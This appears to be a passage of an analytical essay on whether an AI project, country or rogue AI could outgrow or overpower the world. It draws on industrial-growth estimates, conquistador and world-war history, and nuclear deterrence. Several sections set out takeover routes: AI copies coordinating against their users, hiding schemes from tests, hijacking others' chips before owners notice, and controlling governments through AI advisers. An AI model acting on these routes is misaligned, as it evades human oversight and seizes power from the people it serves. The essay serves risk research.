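| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Monopoly needed from $1 trillion | From $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods, with some output consumed | 2.2 years | 19 years | 12 years |
| Forethought's rough figure | 1 year | 8.6 years | 5.3 years |
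| Best existing or historical methods | 4–8 months | 2.9–5.8 years | 1.8–3.5 years |
| Miniature machine shops | 5 weeks | 10 months | 6 months |
| Energy limit with advanced solar power | 10 days to a month | 3–9 months | 2–5 months |

Starting from $1 trillion, only the last row fits within nine months, and it describes an upper limit that perhaps nobody will reach. In every row based on known factories, the company would need years longer.

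Chips could make matters worse. A reader of the first part had long thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year would be the main obstacle, though on reflection he judged it unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. In Binder's tables, data centers make up only half a percent of the fastest-growing economy's output. This shows that chips would use few of the economy's resources, but chip factories could still be slow to build, and a shortage of even a small input can limit growth.

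All of this assumes that AI can run a factory without people, and Binder does not think current systems are close. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the general objection that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables can be used to estimate how quickly an automated economy could copy itself, but not when, or whether, robots will be good enough to run factories without people.

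### Why Davidson came to find the company case more plausible

Davidson originally thought physical capital was unlikely to double every month soon after AI matched human ability, and that a doubling time of a year was more likely. According to a note Forethought later added to the essay, he now thinks the calculation should use the far more capable AI that would exist just after a rapid burst of software improvement, and he considers it more plausible that physical capital could double fast enough.

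Forethought estimates from other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before learning from experience doubled the growth rate. If the company's capital first doubles in a year and its growth rate then doubles after every third doubling of capital, the company passes $400 trillion in about 5.2 years, compared with 8.6 years at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubles after every doubling of capital, the company needs two years. If smarter AI cut the first doubling to four months, these times would fall to 21 months and eight months.

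So the company can win within nine months, but only with a fast start and a learning curve at the optimistic end of the range. The curves are weak evidence, since they mostly describe how costs fell in industries such as chemicals and energy, which weren't trying to double every few weeks. More intelligence would presumably help the company learn more from each robot it built, but some progress requires physical experiments, which may have to wait for the factories the company is trying to build.

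Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which Forethought takes as a hint of how fast machines might eventually copy themselves. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* proposes breeding a mass of fast-growing tissue and reshaping it into large biological robots that would build ordinary factories, though nobody has built such a robot.

### Kokotajlo's small country

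Kokotajlo makes a stronger claim than Davidson. He pictures a takeoff in which AI takes over AI research and improves so fast that a few months' lead is enormous. He thinks the United States could obviously then outgrow the rest of the world. He argues that China could too, and perhaps even Israel, given a six-month lead and no war or trade embargo.

His first version of the example gave Israel 5 percent of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much. He withdrew it because the Americans would use that compute to catch up. Instead, he supposes that Israel has superintelligent AI (AI far better than people at nearly everything) and that the United States needs six more months to get it. The compute shares of real countries are therefore an argument against the example, but not against the mechanism it illustrates.

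The leader gains factories and resources through trade. It earns a great deal from software, medicines, films and consulting, which need few factories, and spends the money on minerals, machines and labor to build robot factories at home. It sells its second-best AI and keeps the best. Buyers accept this because the second-best is still much better than anything they could make or buy elsewhere. Once the leader's robot economy is large enough, it no longer needs their money and stops trading. Kokotajlo thinks a single company could do the same.

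He also weights capital by its usefulness for further growth when he asks whether the leader owns a majority, so a steelworks counts and a shopping mall hardly does. Binder's figures suggest that this matters a lot. The six industries that would produce most of the goods in the fastest-growing economy (construction, machinery, two metals industries, vehicles and electronics) now produce about a tenth of American output. If they also hold about a tenth of the world's capital, the total to beat is $40 trillion, and a company with $1 trillion of the right machines needs 5.3 doublings instead of 8.6. The one-tenth share of capital is a guess, but weighting capital this way clearly reduces the number of doublings needed.

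The next table shows how fast different leaders' capital would have to double for them to pass everyone else in six months. It uses each country's share of world output as a rough proxy for its share of physical capital, and again treats the others' capital as constant.

| Leader | Starting share | Doublings needed | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 1.5 | 3.9 months |
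| China | 16.8% | 2.3 | 2.6 months |
| A country with 1 percent | 1% | 6.6 | 4 weeks |
| Davidson's company | 0.25% | 8.6 | 3 weeks |

The United States needs about the fastest speed that Binder thinks existing methods could sustain. China needs somewhat better technology. The small country and the company need speeds found only at the bottom of the previous table, so Kokotajlo's extension from large countries to small ones depends almost entirely on new technology arriving within the same six months.

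In his scenario, superintelligent AIs would work out the theory of very small self-copying machines in advance, then spend the company's money on thousands of laboratories around the world to run the few experiments still needed. He puts the chance of this working in under three months between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5 percent.

### What the owners of factories could do

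Davidson accepts that a leader would outgrow everyone else if it gained half of the useful physical capital within six months. He doubts that it could gain that much so quickly, but he thinks this is more likely if powerful AI arrives later, because robotics will have had longer to improve. His main additional objection concerns companies that already know how to make things.

The leader could build new chip factories fastest with help from ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Both firms could demand a large part of the gains in return. ASML could also refuse, wait six months and make a deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answers that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to serve a new customer. Davidson thinks hacking would fail, because such firms keep their secrets on machines without an internet connection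 and in people's heads. Going around ASML to its suppliers would take many months, because ASML's own plants are the product of years of the suppliers' output.

A delay of many months would use up a company's six-month lead, so Davidson's point is strong as long as a rival is about to catch up. It fails if the leader could stop every rival from building comparable AI for years, for instance by sabotage, because ASML would then gain nothing by waiting. Davidson considers this Kokotajlo's best argument. Whether the company can convert its lead then depends less on how fast robots multiply than on how long it can keep others from having similar AI.

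The leader would also be building on territory that other governments control. The German government can tax or close a robot factory in Germany, whoever designed the robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build the best AI but still come to dominate industry. A state with many factories and no scruples about rebuilding its economy around robots could gain more from the leader's AI than the leader does.

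### What governments would probably do

In Davidson's calculation, a company owns $8 trillion of capital after three months and $64 trillion after six, which is more than the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in the whole American economy. It is then still three doublings from its goal. A company could hide a better training method but not its factories, so it could reach that goal only if its government watched the largest industrial build-up in history for half a year and did not intervene.

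Governments have acted faster than that. The United States temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). An ordinary antitrust case takes years, but a government worried about national security could instead refuse permits, take a controlling stake or seize the plants. It would have reason to worry, because industrial capacity of this size is also the capacity to make weapons.

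Binder argues that regulation would slow an industrial explosion without stopping it. If one state banned the robots, the builders would move to a neighboring one, and a country that refused them would fall behind any rival that allowed them. This is a good argument that somebody will build the factories, but a much weaker one that a single company could prevail by building them. Competition among countries to host the plants would help the company find a site, but each host would tax and control the plants on its territory and want the same technology for its own firms.

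Davidson thinks one project would have a real chance of outgrowing the world if it had a monopoly on AI inside the United States and the government's support. The government could then supply land, power and protection from foreign takeover bids. But the project would be close to a state program, and the government could change who ran it.

### Resources nobody owns yet

A project or country could also avoid competing for existing factories by taking things that have no owner. Forethought lists the high seas, patents and, above all, solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy able to use the rest could grow about a billionfold before it ran out of sunlight.

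Suppose the leader produces a share s of world output and takes a fraction f of new resources that could support N times as much output as today's economy. Its new share is

(s + fN) / (1 + N)

When N is a billion, s hardly matters and the leader's share is essentially f. If everybody takes new resources in proportion to their present output, then f equals s, so a country with 60 percent of the economy keeps 60 percent, and a country without a majority doesn't gain one. If the first to arrive can take nearly everything, f might be 99 percent, and a leader with far less than half of world output would end up with almost all of it.

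It is unclear which of these would happen. Countries that expected the leader to dominate them would have strong reasons to stop it and to start their own space programs. The leader might persuade them not to interfere by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or being first might bring an advantage that latecomers could not overcome. Davidson leaves the question open, while Kokotajlo expects whoever builds the spacecraft to decide who owns what they reach. Davidson replies that others could use their earnings to buy the technology and go themselves, and Kokotajlo answers that the leader would not sell it to them.

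Reaching the resources would also take time. The sunlight that falls on the Earth carries roughly ten thousand times as much energy as people now use, and the sun's total output is at least a billion times larger than that. Growing from today's energy use to the sun's total output would take about forty doublings, or forty years at one doubling a year and more than three years at one a month. A lead of six or nine months would cover only the start of that growth, so the leader would have to claim the resources long before it could use them, and stop others from launching in the meantime.

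A country could still make a temporary majority of world output permanent by seizing resources in proportion to its share. Suppose it has 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, others catch up and its share of output falls back. But if it takes 90 percent of the solar system's energy while it is ahead, it keeps that energy after others catch up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts races for resources beyond the Earth among the decisions that may come in quick succession and prove hard to reverse.

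## How a project could prevail with much less than half, or fail with more

A majority of world output looks like the most a project would need to prevail. If it produced more than everyone else combined, it could win by brute force, and any cleverer strategy would require a smaller share.

The bound holds only if attacking is no harder than defending. Suppose one unit of a project's resources can overcome e units of everybody else's. A project with a share s of the total then has the upper hand if es is greater than 1 − s, so it needs

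s > 1 / (1 + e)

| Defending effort that one unit of attacking effort overcomes (e) | Share of the total the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 75% |
| 1/15 | 94% |

A company of Anthropic's size would need an e of about 1,900. Because e combines technology, skill, surprise and the willingness to fight, nobody can measure it before a conflict. The formula also assumes that both sides commit the same fraction of their resources. Historians can at least look at who won past conflicts and how much the winners had.

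### Five hundred Spaniards and their allies

The three conquests described in Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) seem to imply an enormous e. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he ruled an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque of Portugal seized ports that controlled much of the trade of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

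In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says better technology helped the invaders win, but he thinks their technological advantage was far from overwhelming. The Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, and many of the men swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent decades taking ports and building forts around Africa. If so, an AI would need to be only somewhat better than its opponents.

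Historians object that the Spaniards did not fight alone. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the Aztecs for decades, supplied tens of thousands of these warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo says he thinks the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. Matthew Restall makes a similar case in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, which according to Publishers Weekly presents the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives.

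With the allies included, the two armies were of similar size and e was somewhere near 1. The Spaniards were about 1 percent of the winning side, yet they came to rule the other 99 percent. Carballo attributes this partly to a misunderstanding. Native empires taxed the cities they defeated and left their politics and religion largely alone, so Cortés's allies expected something similar from Spain, which was beginning to rule its conquests directly. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but the Spaniards broke many of the treaties they had signed.

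Matthew Barnett raised the other objection in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay. He argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests, and that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity. Kokotajlo replied that even after losing 90 percent of their people, the empires would have been about a thousand times stronger on paper than the invaders, instead of ten thousand times. Barnett thought this missed the point, because a society that loses most of its people and leaders can do far less than a tenth of what it did before.

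Barnett is more convincing about the Incas, because an epidemic had killed their emperor and his heir and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo is more convincing about the early stages of the conquest of Mexico, where Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox spread. Kokotajlo initially added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

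Disease did not help Afonso, as a 2016 review of Roger Crowley's book *Conquerors* points out, and his opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority in Asia, deferred to the strong states on land, and won control of the sea largely by default because those states cared little about it. Afonso did have to beat Ottoman fleets and capture Malacca, a city with many more soldiers than he had. But he wanted a set of ports, and the great land empires had little reason to spend their full strength on keeping them. An AI might have the same advantage if it sought control of something its opponents undervalued, but only until they understood what they had given up.

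### Britain with 8 percent

Britain later ruled far more people with a small share of world output. Figures for 1913 in Mark Harrison's *Why the Rich Won* (2004) imply that Britain produced about 8 percent of world output. Its colonies, excluding dominions such as Canada and Australia, had eight times its population and produced about as much. Together, Britain and these colonies had about 17 percent of world output and almost a quarter of the world's people.

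The colonies' half of that output added little to British power. Most of it went to feeding the colonial populations, colonial governments found it hard to tax, and it was far from any European battlefield. Harrison concludes that in the First World War, Britain gained much more from trade with the United States and Canada than from possessing India. A project that took control of a large, poor country would likewise gain much less power than the country's share of world output would suggest.

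With 8 percent, Britain could rule a great many people who were much poorer and did not unite against it, but it could never have overpowered the other industrial countries combined. It needed allies even to defeat Germany.

### Output and victory in the world wars

The two world wars are better tests of how much a share of output matters, because each side committed nearly everything it had. In *The economics of World War II* (1998), Harrison adds up the output of the great powers on each side as the alliances stood in 1942. In 1938 the future Allies produced 2.4 times as much as the Axis powers (Germany, Italy and Japan). The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, after Germany had occupied France, then rose to 3.1 in 1944 and 5.0 in 1945.

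A country's war effort also depends on the share of its output it spends on war. The last column of the table multiplies each country's output by Harrison's estimate of that share. These figures are rough because they leave out France and Austria and mix different ways of measuring prices.

| Year | Allied output per unit of Axis output | Allied war spending per unit of Axis war spending |
|---|---|---|
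| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The Allies had twice the Axis's output in 1940 but only 1.1 times its war spending, because the Axis had mobilized first. The United States spent 2 percent of its income on the military in 1940, 11 percent in 1941 and 42 percent in 1943. Even the 1.1 overstates the Allies' position, because it includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which had not yet entered the war. After France fell, Britain's output was $316 billion (in 1990 prices, without its empire), compared with $561 billion for Germany, Austria and Italy. Germany's early success came partly from fighting a few opponents at a time.

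Harrison concludes that output decides a war only if the attacker fails to win quickly. Germany came close to a quick victory in 1914, before the Battle of the Marne, and again in 1941, before the Battle of Moscow. After each battle, the larger side had time to mobilize its resources. By his count, the Allies in the First World War began with 2.9 times the output of their opponents and ended with 4.6 times, and still took four years to win. In both wars, the side with at least twice its opponents' output won, but two wars are a tiny sample, and neither included a side with only a bare majority.

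The output ratio was a weaker predictor on individual fronts. Soviet output was 0.7 times Germany's in 1942 and 1943, yet the Soviet Union drove the German army back. It had more than twice Germany's population, spent about 60 percent of its income on the war and received supplies from its allies. The British and Americans built up roughly a three-to-one advantage over the forces they faced.

In 2019, Kokotajlo guessed that the Axis in 1941 rated about 300 Elo points below the rest of the world combined. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the Axis, which had a third of the great powers' output, a 15 percent chance of winning. The rating is only a guess, but since the Axis lost, it is hard to call 15 percent too low.

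These wars suggest that the outcome against a fast-moving project would depend on how much of its larger share the rest of the world has ready to use, which may be very little. The United States needed about two years to move roughly 30 percent of its output into war production, and the Soviet Union, with the enemy on its territory, moved 44 percent in the same time. A project that could win within two months would face only the armies, chips and factories already committed against it. If it failed to win in that time, its small share would start to become a serious disadvantage.

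### The United States in 1945

After the war the United States led a large alliance but did not come to rule the world, although its position at the end of the war looks like a winning one. It was then producing 52 percent of the combined output of the eight countries in Harrison's table, and more than four times as much as the Soviet Union. (Its share of world output was smaller, since the table leaves out countries such as China, India and Canada.) It was also the only country with nuclear weapons for the next four years.

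One reason the United States did not conquer the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons is that it may not have been able to. The Manhattan Project had made four bombs by the end of the war, and only one was left after the army tested one and dropped two on Japan. American factories made more in the next few years, but conquering and occupying the Soviet Union would have taken much more than bombs.

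American leaders also did not want to try. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that these leaders expected the public not to tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and that they didn't want another war or the reputation of an aggressor. Under Bostrom's definition, an advantage is still decisive if its holder declines to use it, so the restraint of the 1940s is poor evidence about what the country could have done. It is also unclear whether a project would show the same restraint. The head of a company has no voters to answer to, though also no army, and an AI acting on its own aims might care nothing for its reputation.

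The American lead then shrank in peacetime, even though the United States had started with more output than the other great powers combined. By the late 1980s, Harrison reports, income per head in the leading west European countries and Japan was 70 to 80 percent of the American level. The United States traded with these countries and they adopted its methods, which a leader trying to outgrow the world would have to prevent. Growth was also far less superexponential than the half-of-output argument requires.

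### Taking over a government

A project could control output that it does not produce. If a company with 0.05 percent of world output gained real control of the American government, it would have a say over a quarter of world output, about 500 times its own share, without growing at all. If the government then spent 42 percent of national income on the company's aims, as it did on the Second World War, the company would direct about 11 percent of world output. Christiano's distinction between a nation, which might prevail, and a company, which could not, would not hold for such a company.

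The conquistadors did something like this. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him. Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor, gave orders through him for months, killed him, and later ruled through another puppet, Manco Inca.

Both arrangements were fragile. The Aztec capital rebelled within months, and the Spaniards killed the emperor and had to fight their way out with heavy losses. Manco Inca escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his followers drifted away. The conquest of Peru took about forty years. Control of a ruler lasts only as long as people obey the ruler, so a project that blackmailed a president would hold much less than a quarter of world output.

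Kokotajlo describes a less violent version, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. He thinks of conquest mainly as a diplomatic process. A would-be ruler persuades people to obey by winning battles and by looking like the claimant everyone else is about to obey. Each victory adds allies for the next one. An army that grew this way from 1,000 soldiers would reach 100,000 in fewer than seven doublings.

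If this is right, the size of the conqueror's advantage matters less than whether it is enough to keep the process going. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk compared it to an epidemic, whose final extent depends mostly on the size of the population. But no empire has covered the world. Another reader thought premodern empires tended to stop growing at about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation in a war of succession.

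Distance, language and inheritance broke up those empires. An AI could send messages and translate easily and would not need an heir, so these limits would probably apply to it less. Like Cortés in the palace, it would have more trouble keeping its hold over officials, who could stop taking its advice unless they had lost the ability to run things without it. A government that noticed what was happening could also take over the company.

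### Being best at one task

Under Hanson's argument, a project could still steal what it cannot invent. Theft could work like biological warfare in Sotala's example, with a small edge in one ability substituting for a large lead in everything. Sotala cites security expert Bruce Schneier's point that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt to break into a network has a 1 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. An AI can easily make 300 attempts.

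Theft can give a project everything its rivals know, but any lead over all of them combined must come from its own discoveries. Suppose again that a project finds 30 percent of new ideas and keeps them secret, its rivals keep another 40 percent secret, and the remaining 30 percent are public. If the project steals all its rivals' secrets, it can use every idea, while the others could use only 70 percent even if they pooled everything. The project would then have about 43 percent more ideas than the rest of the world combined, a lead of half a doubling. A project that found only 10 percent of new ideas would be just 11 percent ahead, even if it stole every secret.

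Compute is different because owners can't use their chips once they are stolen. A project with 11 percent of the world's compute needs to get about eight times as much out of each chip as everyone else to do half of the world's AI labor. If it hijacked a quarter of everyone else's chips, it would have 33 percent of the compute and would need to get only about twice as much out of each chip. But owners can switch off chips that stop working for them, so the project would have to hide what it was doing or finish before they noticed.

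Schneier adds that society usually wins anyway, because attackers rarely do enough damage to destroy it. Sotala also points out that how much ability an attacker needs depends on its aims. An AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi could use a plague, while one that wants to keep living people happy would need a gentler method and probably much more skill.

### Copies that act together

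If an AI's copies stopped working for their users and pursued a common aim, they would together hold a large share of cognitive labor that no project owned. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that such copies could defeat all of humanity, by which he means that people could end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

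The argument depends on how many copies of the model could run. Suppose training a model takes as much computing as running one copy of it for 300 million years. Servers that can finish the training in a year can then run 300 million copies at once. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* cites a similar estimate by Karnofsky, that the first human-level AI could run as up to hundreds of millions of copies for a year. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* puts that at about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could start on the training servers alone and then try to acquire more.

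Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a lower number of copies but a higher speed. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do the work of 50 million people, if nothing in the outside world slowed them down.

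Neither number is close to half of the world's mental workers. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world* describes AIs doing most of the world's thinking at a later stage, when the world's hardware could run tens or hundreds of billions of them.

The copies' share depends on which of them act together. The table uses illustrative figures of 30 percent of all AI labor for the leading model and 75 percent for the top three models together.

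| AI labor compared with human mental labor | All AIs | Top three models | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixtieth | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 50% | 38% | 15% |
| Ten times as much | 91% | 68% | 27% |

The first row roughly matches the chips operating at the end of 2025, generously assuming that AI could already do whole jobs. In the last row, the leading model still has only 27 percent of the total, and it would need 55 percent of all AI labor to reach half. So the danger of a majority comes mainly from several models acting together, or from a single model with most of the market.

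One suggestion is that copies of an AI could cooperate without communicating. Each copy would expect the others to reason as it does, so it could choose a plan knowing that they would choose the same one. This works best if all the copies face the same situation, but in practice they have different instructions, users and information. A copy reviewing contracts may never see the evidence that led another copy to a plan.

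Secrecy would also be difficult, because a test that exposes one copy of an AI would probably expose the rest. But copies would be less prone than people to isolated leaks. If each of 10,000 human conspirators had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the plot away, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Copies do not behave independently, so if one would keep the secret, nearly all of them probably would.

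Kokotajlo expects AIs to be able to take over even while competing fiercely, because the conquistadors did. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war against each other during the conquest of Peru, yet the Spaniards still won. But they shared a language, a religion and a king, and both sides in Peru could expect to do better under Spanish rule than under Inca rule, whichever side won. Models from rival companies might share much of their training data but little else.

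*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but questions whether so many copies would be needed. The example of the conquistadors is consistent with this, since they never did most of the work on their own side. But a small number of copies would need allies or an edge in some key task, so this route combines the others.

### Coalitions and the defenders' own AI

In both world wars, the attackers' success created new enemies. By 1918, governments representing 64 percent of the world's prewar output had entered the war on the Allied side, including the United States, which had stayed out for nearly three years. Japan's attack brought the Americans into the Second World War, and Germany's brought in the Soviet Union. This is the reverse of Kokotajlo's snowball, in which each victory adds allies.

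Whether the rest of the world joins a winner or unites against it probably depends on who looks most threatening at the time. The Tlaxcaltecs feared the Aztec empire, so they allied with a few hundred Spaniards who looked useful against it. A project building the largest industrial economy in history would be an obvious target for a coalition, but one that supplied advice and software to a country worried about its rival might be allied against that rival until it fell.

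Defenders would also have AI. Kokotajlo thinks a system could take over a world full of lesser AIs under human control even if it were only slightly better than them, as the conquistadors were only slightly better than the Aztecs. But the Aztecs couldn't breed horses or make guns in two years, while AI developers have recently caught up with each other in months. Defenders who were slightly behind in technology but held most of the chips would start from a much stronger position than the Aztecs did. Their AI would protect them less if they had bought it from the project they feared, and not at all if the danger came from the model itself and they were running copies of it.

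### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons weaken the link between output and victory more than anything in the world wars did. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy tells Rodriguez, so the United States has about 94 percent of their combined output. It still cannot force Russia to give up anything Russia regards as vital, because Russia could threaten nuclear war.

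This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, lists three ways to remove it. An attacker could destroy all the other side's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defenses good enough to stop the weapons that survive a first strike.

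AI could help with each of these. It could sift satellite images and intercepted signals for mobile missile launchers far faster than human analysts can. Submarines are much harder to find, because the ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and their makers design them to be quieter than the sea around them. The attacker would also have to find every one. Suppose a country has twelve submarines at sea and an AI has a 95 percent chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all twelve is 54 percent. If the chance for each is 99 percent, the chance of finding all twelve is 89 percent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would still be a catastrophe for the attacker.

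Defenders can also lower these odds cheaply. They can put nets over roads, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster or play recordings of submarines into the water. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker can test its sensors and software, but it cannot rehearse a simultaneous strike on every weapon its rival has, so a leader would have to risk whole cities on an AI's assurance that nothing would go wrong. Attacks on launch networks may be the most promising method, since even a bunker hundreds of meters underground needs a connection to the missiles, but an attacker cannot test them on the real target either.

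Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a very fast takeoff might open a period in which the attacker improves faster than its rivals adapt. Rivals would see new missile defenses or a network of underwater sensors and have time to respond, but they might not notice that better analysis of data the attacker already collects had made their submarines vulnerable. Winter-Levy and Lalwani still expect armies and governments to adopt new technology slowly, especially when a mistake could start a nuclear war. An AI that gave its own orders would avoid this delay, but it would first need control of the weapons.

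Even an unchallenged technological lead doesn't guarantee obedience. The United States was far ahead of its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. It fought them with limited aims and a small part of its output, so they are weaker evidence about a power that would use everything it had.

Nuclear deterrence is strongest against a country that attacks another from outside, because the victim knows whom to strike back at and the attacker has cities to lose. But a company running an AI project may have computers in several countries, including the one it threatens, and bombing them would kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. Nuclear weapons are also no defense against a project that gains control of the government that owns them.
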